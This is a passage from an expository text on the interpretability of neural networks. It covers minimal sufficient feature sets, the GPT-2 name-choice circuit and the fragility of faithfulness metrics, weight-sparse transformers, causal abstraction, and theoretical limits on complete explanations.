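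Finding a smallest sufficient set is harder still. Even a correct guess has to be verified with the hard check, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose just ten pixels from an image of 784. Barceló and colleagues showed that deciding whether any sufficient set has at most *k* features is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe contains harder problems than coNP. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that it is just as hard to guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of slightly less than √*n* of the smallest, where *n* is the number of features.

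Both problems are easy for a classifier that compares one weighted sum of the features with a threshold. To check a set, we give each free feature its least favourable value and see whether the decision changes. To find a smallest set, we fix features one at a time, starting with those that could move the sum furthest towards the threshold, until the remaining features cannot change the decision. The results on how hard these problems are concern the worst case, though, and verifiers do succeed on some neural networks.

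### Networks, set sizes and run times

Most experiments use small images, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10's colour photographs, which have 1,024. In the results below, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each free pixel can vary only within a small range around its actual value. The results come from different networks and computers, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

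| Source | Network and images | Range | Pixels in the set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | 20 ReLU units, digits | ±0.1 | 71 of 784 | 65 seconds with an earlier search method |
| Bassan and colleagues | 1,400 units, digits | ±0.01 | 204 of 784 | 100-second limit |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | seven layers, photographs | ±0.008 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 ReLU units, digits | ±0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |

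De Palma and colleagues report that earlier researchers could compute provably minimal sufficient sets of inputs only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. They made the search up to 13 times faster on their smallest network. On their largest, the usual algorithm took about four hours per digit, averaged over only three digits. It kept 452 pixels, every one because the verifier ran out of time without finding a counterexample. The set was sufficient, but nobody could tell whether it was close to minimal.

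Their alternative is to let the undecided pixels vary too while testing the remaining ones. This produced the result in the last row, where the verifier found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels and left 250 undecided. The result is more informative than a list of timeouts, but it doesn't prove that the 207 pixels are needed, because the undecided pixels were also varying and might be able to change the decision on their own. This network has about 17 million weights, compared with billions in a large language model.

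In the experiment with photographs, exact methods ran out of time or memory. Boumazouza and colleagues used faster but looser bounds, and their main step freed 476 pixels on average, leaving the 548 in the table. They report that the complete procedure freed only 241 on average, so the final sets may be considerably larger. Results on a network that recognises traffic signs show that a minimal set need not be small. The same approach took 7 seconds to find sets averaging 322 features, without proving them minimal. An earlier method that aims at minimal sets took 185 seconds, and its sets averaged 338 features.

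Even the 204 pixels in the second row are hard to interpret, although researchers commonly assume that smaller sets explain more. These pixels guarantee the decision only if no other pixel changes by more than one hundredth of the scale.

### Settling for a weaker guarantee

Restricting the range makes verification easier, but the guarantee covers only inputs close to the original. Suppose a lender requires an income of £30,000, and an applicant without a guarantor earns £40,000. If her income may vary by only £5,000, the sufficient set need not include it, although the lender would refuse her at £20,000. If the range is narrow enough, the set need not include any features. The empty set then counts as sufficient, which shows that the decision is stable within that range but not what it is based on.

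*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) studies another relaxation, which requires only that the decision stay the same with high probability when the free features take random values. Whether the fixed features suffice then depends on how we choose those values. In the original lending example, if we fix only the high income, and a past default and a guarantor each have a 50% chance, the lender approves 75% of the time. If only 10% of applicants have a past default, it approves 95% of the time. With a required probability of 90%, high income is therefore sufficient in the second population but not in the first.

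One pass of the deletion algorithm also no longer guarantees a minimal set, because adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Suppose an applicant has a high income, a past default and a guarantor. In the first population, fixing her high income gives a 75% chance of approval, but fixing the past default as well lowers this to 50%. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, even with the relaxation, computing minimal sets remains hard for neural networks.

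A program can test random samples instead of proving that a set is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues compared their verified method with two such programs, Anchors and SIS. Anchors took about half a second per digit, compared with two minutes for the verified method, but only 25% of its sets were sufficient within the small range. On photographs the figure was 3%, and for SIS it was zero. Anchors is designed to find sets that are only nearly sufficient, so these results do not mean that it fell short of its design goal, but its output does not guarantee sufficiency.

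### Inputs that never occur

Sufficient sets can also be large because the definition covers inputs that nobody will submit. If the verifier lets 500 pixels of a photograph take any value, it must account for patterns of coloured speckle that no camera would produce. The network may well change its decision on one of these, and the algorithm then has to keep another pixel fixed.

Ruling out impossible inputs can shorten the sufficient sets. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) gives the invented example of a company that uses a classifier to choose students for interviews by the courses they have taken. For one student, the original sufficient set is that she took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. Once the company excludes impossible combinations of courses, probability drops out, because the other two facts are enough to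 determine the decision. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) similarly reports that background knowledge makes such explanations substantially shorter and faster to compute. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring the connections between features can also produce a very large number of redundant sets.

Someone can list the impossible combinations of entries for a loan form or a list of courses, but not for photographs, so researchers would need another program, a detector, to judge which images are realistic. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) analyses classifiers paired with such a detector and proves that the choice of which inputs count as realistic can strongly affect how hard it is to find an explanation. The guarantee also depends on the detector's accuracy, because the proof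 does not cover a genuine photograph that the detector wrongly rejects. People who want to deceive a classifier may deliberately submit unrealistic inputs, so a security engineer has good reason to have the guarantee cover them too.

Sufficient sets of pixels can be large, so another approach is to use features inside the network. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) does this for networks that compare parts of an image with stored prototypes, such as a typical bird's wing. It defines sufficient sets of these internal features and argues that they are easier to interpret than pixels because they refer to concepts people use. A set of three prototypes would be easier to read than 204 scattered pixels. But most networks have no such labelled parts, and even with prototypes, someone has to check that a prototype that looks like a wing responds to wings and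 not to the sky behind them.

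## Testing whether part of a network suffices for a behaviour

A few inputs can settle a classifier's decision, but the network still has to compute the decision from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how much of the network this requires. They look for a circuit, a set of internal parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. To test whether it is necessary, they disable only the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. Neuroscientists run much the same tests when they switch groups of neurons on and off, but someone studying an artificial network can reach every part of it and repeat each run exactly.

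### Disabling part of a network

Wang, Variengien and colleagues carried out a much-studied test of this kind on GPT-2 small, an early language model (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

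GPT-2 small is a *transformer*, the design used in most current language models. Each of its 12 layers has 12 *attention heads*, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and one *MLP*, a block of simple units that processes the information at each word separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total for each word, and all later parts take their input from that total.

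A researcher who wants to disable a head has to decide what to put in place of its output, because training has adjusted the later parts to receive something there. The usual choices are:

- zero, which is simple but arbitrary, and which gave Wang and colleagues noisy results;
- the head's average output over a set of reference sentences (*mean ablation*);
- the head's output on one other sentence (*activation patching*, or *resample ablation*).

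The choice of replacement value affects what information the researcher removes. Suppose a head's output carries two pieces of information, that the next word is a name and that the name is Mary. Setting the output to zero removes both. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences about other people removes "Mary" but keeps "a name", because the next word is a name in all of those sentences.

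Activation patching on our example works like this:

1. Run the model on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", and store the output of every part.
2. Run the model on the original sentence. When the computation reaches the chosen head, replace the head's output with the stored one.
3. Let all the later parts respond to the change, and compare the gap between "Mary" and "John" with the gap in an untouched run.

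If the gap shrinks, the head carried information that helped the model choose between the names. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher makes the same replacement in every part outside the circuit at once.

She can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on the altered sentence and replacing the circuit's outputs with those from the original sentence. If the model predicts "Mary" again, those outputs were enough to restore the prediction. This is a weaker test of the circuit's connections, because the restored signals can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

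### The GPT-2 circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They first patched only the direct route from each head to the output, which showed them which heads acted on it directly. They then patched the routes from earlier heads to those heads, and so on. This method, which they call *path patching*, led them to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Its main steps are simple to state:

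1. Some heads detect that one name, John, has occurred twice.
2. Four heads use this information to turn later heads away from John.
3. Three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

They also tested the name mover heads by calculating what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

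Wang and colleagues then proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. The first is *faithfulness*, which requires the circuit to perform about as well as the whole model. When they replaced all the other heads' outputs with their average outputs, the gap between the two names' scores fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, or 87% of the original. This is good evidence that, among the heads, these 26 contribute most to choosing a name. But they left all the MLPs running, and the model could no longer do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with other parts of the model that Wang and colleagues did not explain.

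To test whether the three name movers were necessary, Wang and colleagues disabled all of them, but the gap between the names shrank by only 5%. Other heads had begun copying the name instead. The researchers added the eight most influential of these "backup" heads to the circuit. They suspected that the backups arose from *dropout*, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

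Removing one set of heads causes backup heads to take over, much as the sultan's mother would have thrown her cannonball if the prince had not. The redundant switches in the earlier voting device were different, because all three pairs were complete before anyone touched a switch. Since removing heads changes what other heads do, the experimenter sees how a damaged model behaves and has to infer from that how the undamaged one works. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite later evidence that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs. They conclude that an intervention can show that a part is causally relevant without showing what it does.

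### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of what the model does. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either one works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an account of the model should include both.

Their second criterion, *completeness*, detects the omission by damaging the circuit and the whole model in the same way. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should still perform alike. Suppose a researcher claims that C₁ is the circuit and disables all of C₁ in both. Nothing is left of her circuit, but the model still works because of C₂, so C₁ is incomplete. In general, for every set of parts K within the circuit, the difference

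|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

should be small, where F is the average gap between the names.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Their circuit passed when they disabled heads at random or disabled whole groups with the same function. It failed when they searched for damaging combinations. Removing some of these sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and the largest difference was 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's original gap. Most of the sets they found this way had no obvious interpretation.

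The third criterion, *minimality*, requires every part of the circuit to make a difference, even if only after the researcher has disabled some of the others. In the imaginary model, disabling part of C₁ has no effect while C₂ works, so she disables C₂ first and then tests the parts of C₁. The legal NESS test similarly counts a director's vote as a cause if it is needed to make some set of votes sufficient. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed, but for some the difference was as small as about 1% of the original gap.

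Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some others. Its average gap was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, although simple tests of completeness showed more easily that it was incomplete. A researcher who used only the faithfulness score would have preferred this circuit and missed the backup heads.

The best evidence for the three-step account is a successful prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

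### What a faithfulness score measures

The 87% score depends on choices that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had used the same method of ablation. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit with different choices. Scores tended to be lower when they replaced outputs with those from a single other sentence rather than with averages. Scores also fell when they disabled heads at every word instead of sparing the positions the circuit specifies, and rose when they disabled individual connections instead of whole heads.

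Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. Disabling connections while taking word positions into account matches the original claim about the circuit most closely. When averages replaced the disabled values, this method gave a median score well above 100%.

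The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. If we average the gaps first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. If we calculate the percentages first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

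Both methods are still in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a version of the first:

faithfulness = average of (circuit − baseline) ÷ average of (model − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's performance when every part has its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1. The paper also applies an ablation to the circuit itself, and performance should then fall to the baseline, for a score of 0. It calls this second score "completeness", though it is much simpler than Wang and colleagues' criterion of that name. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, instead averages a separate fraction for each example. It describes circuit faithfulness as "notoriously fragile" and checks its circuits with two other kinds of intervention.

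A circuit can match the model's gap on average while greatly overshooting it on some sentences and falling far short on others. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the model's gap on a few sentences, and that the percentage varied considerably among the rest.

Reproducing the model's mistakes is a particularly hard test for a circuit, because a circuit can score well on average without reproducing any of them. The test matters when a circuit is meant to explain why a model fails. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) measured how often circuits made the same errors as the full model. For one automatically discovered circuit for the name task, the rate was 9.3%, but it rose to 44.2% when the search used equal numbers of correct and mistaken answers. Adding 63 combinations of head and word position to a circuit raised its rate from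 14.2% to 75.1%. The usual searches had therefore left out at least some of the components needed to reproduce the errors, because those components contributed little to the average score.

The required score also affects the circuit's size. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a network trained normally with one trained to resist misleading inputs, again on the name task. The two needed circuits of the same size to reach 85% faithfulness, but the normally trained network needed a much larger circuit at higher levels. Which network appears to have the simpler mechanism may therefore depend on the threshold.

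### The replacement value helps define the task

One way to try to settle these disagreements is to test the methods on a network whose correct circuit is known. Miller and colleagues did this with tiny transformers whose weights come from a human-written program instead of training. One transformer takes a string of characters and outputs, at each character, the proportion of x's so far. One of its attention heads needs each character's position as input.

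The connection that carries the positions counts as part of the circuit if the researcher sets its signal to zero, because the head then loses the information, but not if she replaces the signal with one from another string, which carries the same positions. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this network, but they had replaced signals with ones from other inputs, while the official answer assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for the search and the official answer, and had all three methods test individual connections, every method found exactly the right circuit.

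They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task is being tested. In GPT-2, replacing the outputs of attention heads with zero would help find the parts that make the next word a name at all. Replacing them with their averages over similar sentences finds the parts that choose which name, given that the next word is a name. This resembles Mackie's causal field, since whatever stays constant across those sentences is treated as background and cannot be identified as part of the cause.

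So some of the disagreement is harmless, because the researchers were answering different questions. But the order of averaging also changes the score, which is a problem because that order doesn't correspond to any question people want to ask about the model.

The choice of replacement sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to do "off-by-one" addition, in which every answer is one more than the true sum. The researchers disabled certain heads in three ways, using zeros, averages, and replacements chosen for each problem. Each time, the off-by-one answers disappeared completely and the model went back to ordinary addition. A result that holds under every reasonable replacement is much stronger evidence than one that depends on a particular choice.

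### Networks trained to have small circuits

Engineers can also try to build networks that are easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so a behaviour is less likely to be spread across the whole network.

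The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm looked for a circuit, the smallest set of units that kept the error below a fixed level while every other unit was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well overall. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. They therefore describe the circuits as necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

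The parts of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads, and the averages come from the whole range of training text rather than from sentences matched to the task. The background therefore contributes less than in the GPT-2 study, so the claim of sufficiency is stronger. The circuit is still sufficient only when the rest of the network is fixed at its averages, and only for examples like those tested.

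One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, determines whether the model closes a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the mark the model writes. Gao and colleagues could explain the role of every part of this circuit, which nobody had done for the 26 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2.

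A second circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, even with the whole network running, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than the ablation scores, because the prediction was about text unlike the examples used to find the circuit.

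Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they will probably never match the most capable systems. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate the internal signals of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These results show that a signal in the sparse model can be used to control the ordinary one, but not that the two contain the same circuit.

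Gao and colleagues also call mean ablation an imperfect test. A unit that is always either 0 or 10 may average 5, a value that later parts of the network never normally receive. They would prefer a version of *causal scrubbing*, in which a researcher replaces each signal with one from another input that should be equivalent if her explanation is right. For the unit that detects the type of quotation mark, she would use its value from another text in double quotation marks and check that nothing changes. This tests whether the unit has its stated role, as well as whether it matters.

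### Attribution graphs

Researchers can build a more readable substitute for some parts of a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way. The MLPs are hard to read because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *transcoder* is a second network trained to imitate an MLP. It has many more units, called *features*, but only a few are active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One feature might respond to his name and another to sport, and the two together might activate a feature for discussions of basketball.

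In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on a particular prompt. Gao and colleagues credit this work with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in deployed models, which their own method cannot do. But they point out that the graphs do not fully explain why attention heads move information from one word rather than another. The connections between features are also too noisy to interpret across all prompts at once, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt.

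An attribution graph therefore explains one output rather than a general ability. A graph for the Michael Jordan sentence does not show whether the same features would produce the answer for another athlete. Its features also belong to the transcoders that stand in for the model's MLPs. If a transcoder reproduces an MLP only approximately, no feature accounts for the difference, even though it is part of the real computation. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits of this kind may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's own mechanism. Researchers can check a graph by intervening on the original model, and a feature that passes this test is at least causally relevant in that model.

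### Is there only one circuit?

Passing a test would mean less if many different circuits could pass it. In Wang and colleagues' hypothetical model, two circuits, C₁ and C₂, are equally faithful and have no parts in common. The effect is overdetermined, and a search for the smallest sufficient circuit would return whichever one it found first.

Repeating a search gives some indication of how often different circuits suffice for the same behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched three times for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, using different random starting points and different examples. On average, the resulting circuits shared between 86% and 100% of their connections, depending on their size. This is reassuring, but all three runs used the same search method. If that method always found the same circuit first, the results would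 be perfectly consistent even if other circuits also sufficed.

Comparing a circuit with random ones is a weaker check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit performed better than all 100. This shows that not just any set of that size would do as well. But if a few quite different circuits did, 100 random draws from an enormous number of sets would almost certainly miss them.

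Different circuits may also be different ways of carrying out one procedure. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the steps of some algorithms stay much the same across training and model sizes, while the heads that carry them out change. They also report that features can differ between runs even when the groups of features cover the same information. There may therefore be one answer to what a model computes even when there are several answers to which parts compute it. But a researcher who gives that one answer needs to say what it means for a network to carry out a given algorithm.

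### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer this with the theory of *causal abstraction*. Their example is a test that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate results:

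- B₁: are the shapes the same?
- B₂: are the faces the same?
- Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

A network could give all the right answers without using this algorithm. To say that it carries out the algorithm, we need to find something in the network that corresponds to B₁ and something that corresponds to B₂, and changing them must have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler causal model that leaves out detail but gets the results of interventions right.

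In a simplified version of a network they describe, x₁ and x₂ represent the two shapes and x₃ and x₄ the two faces, each coded as 0 or 1. The first layer has four ReLU units, which output x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with negative results replaced by 0. The first two units both output 0 if the shapes are the same, and one of them outputs 1 if the shapes differ. The rest of the network compares the total of the first two units with the total of the last two and answers "yes" if the totals are equal.

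The first pair of units can stand for B₁, with equal outputs meaning "same". Suppose both pairs match, so the network outputs "yes". We then set the first pair to 1 and 0, as if the shapes were different. Under the algorithm, changing B₁ alone changes the answer to "no". The network also outputs "no", because its totals are now 1 and 0. If the network's output matches the algorithm's under every such intervention, the network carries out the algorithm in a clear sense.

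In trained networks, a single unit rarely represents a single quantity. Suppose *s* is the total for the shapes and *t* the total for the faces, and one unit outputs *s* + *t* while another outputs *s* − *t*. Neither unit alone represents *s*, but half their sum is *s*, so an experimenter can change *s* without changing *t* by adding the same amount to both units. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found this in a network trained on the shapes-and-faces task. The algorithm did not match any grouping of individual units, but it did match after the researchers rotated the space of unit values, which combines the units linearly.

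### When any algorithm fits

Once we allow combinations of units, we have to decide which ones. Geiger and colleagues report a theorem by Sutter and others (2025) that if a network solves a task, is large enough, and has layers that preserve nearly all the information they receive, then any algorithm for that task is a causal abstraction of the network under some translation of its internal states. So if we allow every combination, and therefore put no restrictions on the translation, every such network carries out every algorithm for the task.

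This can happen with the shapes and faces. When there are only two shapes and two faces, another algorithm also gives the right answer every time. It compares the first shape with the first face and the second shape with the second face, using their codes, and answers "yes" if the two comparisons agree. This is an absurd way to think about the task, because there is no useful sense in which a diamond is the same as a smile or different from it.

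Suppose a layer of some other network has a different pattern of activity for each of the 16 possible inputs. We can make a table that lists, for each pattern, the results of the absurd algorithm's two comparisons on that input. To "change" one comparison, we replace the current pattern with another whose table entry has the result we want. Because the network solves the task, the rest of it then gives the right answer for the new pattern's input, which is also the answer the absurd algorithm predicts. Every intervention therefore succeeds, but only because we put the algorithm into the table.

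This trick fails on the small network with four units. When the two shapes are the same, its first layer carries no information about which shape they are, so no table could recover a comparison between a shape and a face. The theorem's assumption that layers preserve information is therefore important. The required translations can also be extremely complicated. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter and others had great difficulty finding them in experiments, despite having proved that they exist.

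### Restricting the translations

We could exclude the table by allowing only simple translations, such as the linear combinations that gave us *s*. But small networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, so if we allowed only linear translations, we would wrongly conclude that those networks don't represent the sequence. There is some evidence that linear translations are enough for large language models. Researchers have found linear representations of many things in language models, and Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large pretrained model represents such a variable non-linearly. However, most of these researchers looked for linear representations, so they would tend to miss any other kind.

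Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the broad definition. They accept that the network implements the algorithm even when the translation is complicated, because they think such a translation still gives someone real control over the network, at least in principle. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains the network's behaviour. They think such a claim would be nearly enough if we wanted to understand only one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But people usually want to know what the network will do with inputs they have not tried, or after further training.

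New inputs can separate the two algorithms for shapes and faces. If we add a third shape, coded 2, we can present shapes 0 and 2 with faces 0 and 1. Both pairs differ, so the sensible algorithm answers "yes". The absurd one compares each shape's code with a face's code, and answers "no" because 0 matches 0 but 2 does not match 1. A "yes" from the network would be good evidence for the sensible algorithm, because the table we made for the original 16 inputs gave us no reason to expect it. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists was good evidence for the same reason.

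Geiger and colleagues report that linear methods have helped researchers predict how language models behave on variations of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. This supports the restriction to linear methods in those cases but does not establish it as a general rule. They expect that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between sets of tasks.

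If we accept this reply, we can no longer claim that interventions on a fixed set of inputs can always identify one correct algorithm. An explanation also depends partly on which new inputs a researcher cares about, as van Fraassen held that it depends on the contrast in a question. This dependence seems acceptable because, once she has chosen the inputs, the network's outputs determine which algorithm predicted them correctly. But two algorithms may agree on every input tried so far, and she then has no behavioural evidence for choosing between them.

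## Whether a whole network can be explained completely

Each circuit found so far accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing a name or closing a quotation mark. A complete explanation of a language model would have to cover thousands more. Researchers have proved a few theorems about whether this is possible, and they have tried it on very small networks. The rest is conjecture, and the theorems are easy to overinterpret.

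### Descriptions that are too short

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a trained network as a function that assigns an output to every possible input, and an explanation as a simpler function that imitates it. Rao measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because adding an interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another.

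Rao's *complexity gap theorem* says that an explanation much simpler than the network must differ from it on some input. The proof is short:

1. Let *f* be the function the network computes, and suppose its shortest program has 1,000,000 bits.
2. Someone offers an explanation *g* that fits in a program of 900,000 bits.
3. If *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input, the program for *g* would also be a program for *f*.
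4. Then *f* would have a program of 900,000 bits, which contradicts the first step.
5. So *g* gives a different output from *f* for at least one input.

Rao's statement requires *g* to be shorter by some constant margin, although the proof doesn't need one if we measure both programs in the same language. The argument is sound, but it nearly restates the definition, because it amounts to saying that nothing shorter than the shortest program will suffice. It also applies to every function, whether or not a neural network computes it.

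The minimum length of a complete explanation depends on the function the network computes, not on the network's size. A network with a million weights could imitate the earlier device with 101 switches, which a one-line rule describes exactly. We usually cannot tell whether a proposed explanation is too short, because no general procedure calculates Kolmogorov complexity. For a real network, we have only an upper limit on this complexity, which is the combined length of the weights file and the program that runs it.

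The theorem guarantees that a description that is too short has at least one error, but it may have only one. Suppose the builder of that device picked one arrangement of the switches by tossing 101 coins and made the device break its majority rule for that arrangement. A full description has to specify the arrangement, which takes about 101 extra bits. "It fires when more than half the switches are on" is therefore too short to be entirely correct, but it is wrong for only one of about 2.5 × 10³⁰ arrangements.

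An explanation can also be wrong for every input, but only slightly. Suppose a function adds a constant to its input, and the constant has a million decimal places with no pattern. If we keep only the first 20 places, every output is wrong, but never by more than 10⁻²⁰. Rao derives a minimum for the largest error, but it is only the smallest difference between two possible outputs. If the outputs are yes and no, this means at least one answer is wrong, but if they can be any real number, there is no smallest difference and the minimum is zero.

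For some functions, any short explanation must be wrong on many inputs. Imagine a table that lists every possible input, with a yes or no beside each chosen by coin toss. Rao's method of proof shows that if the table is large, programs shorter than about 18% of it will almost certainly all be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Each has so small a chance of matching three quarters of the coin tosses that it is very unlikely any of them does. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but this is too strong. A program could store 60% of the table, answer "no" to everything else, and be right about 80% of the time.

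Rao also argues that explanations of smooth functions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This is true of explanations that take the form of a table. If we divide the range of each input into ten steps and record one output for each combination, two inputs need 100 entries, while an image of 784 pixels needs 10⁷⁸⁴. But some smooth functions have much shorter explanations, such as the average brightness of the 784 pixels, which we can describe exactly in one line.

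Useful networks are trained on data that, unlike coin tosses, contains regularities. If a network gives good answers to new inputs, it must have learned some of them, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. The theorem doesn't determine whether a particular network is more like the table or the switches, so researchers have to study the network to find out.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

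A short explanation may exist even if no one can find it. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analysed how much computation it takes to answer questions about circuits. They proved that basic questions of this kind are infeasible to answer for standard neural networks, even approximately. They were responding to a common belief that researchers can quickly reverse-engineer an artificial network because they can observe and alter every part of it.

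Even with complete access to a network, we may be unable to tell whether a circuit that works for every input must include a particular unit. Suppose a network has 300 inputs, each on or off, and one unit that reverses the output whenever it is active. An engineer has wired this unit to become active exactly when the inputs satisfy a thousand constraints, such as "input 5 is on, or input 17 is off, or input 212 is on". The circuit must include the unit if some arrangement of the inputs satisfies all the constraints, but not otherwise. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible arrangements, and nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly.

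Like the result on sufficient feature sets, this result concerns the worst case. The proof doesn't show how often training produces the hard networks.

Researchers can also make the problem easier. Wang and colleagues found their 26 attention heads without showing that no smaller circuit would work, and Gao and colleagues changed the training so that circuits would be easier to find. Researchers are also still working on automatic searches with guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). But a complete explanation would need circuits for thousands of behaviours, so even moderately difficult searches could together require an impractical amount of computation.

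### Explanations that shorten a proof

If complete explanations are hard to find, we need a way to tell how close an incomplete one comes. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using the explanation to prove that the network performs well. They studied small transformers with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs. The task, "Max-of-*K*", was to read *K* numbers and output the largest.

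Suppose a network's input is four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. We can prove exactly how accurate the network is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs and counting the right answers. This takes a lot of computation but doesn't require understanding how the network works. At the other extreme, we can prove in one line that the accuracy is at least 0%, but this is useless because it holds for any network.

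A good explanation gives us something in between. Suppose we think the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simple case, we could use the weights to check that each number gets more attention than any smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons. We could then check that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. If the explanation is right, this much shorter proof still shows that the accuracy is high.

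Such a proof can therefore be judged by its length and by how close its guaranteed accuracy is to the actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism makes shorter proofs possible. They also found that the guaranteed accuracy can be used to grade an explanation. If the explanation misdescribes part of the network, the proof has to allow for the difference, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

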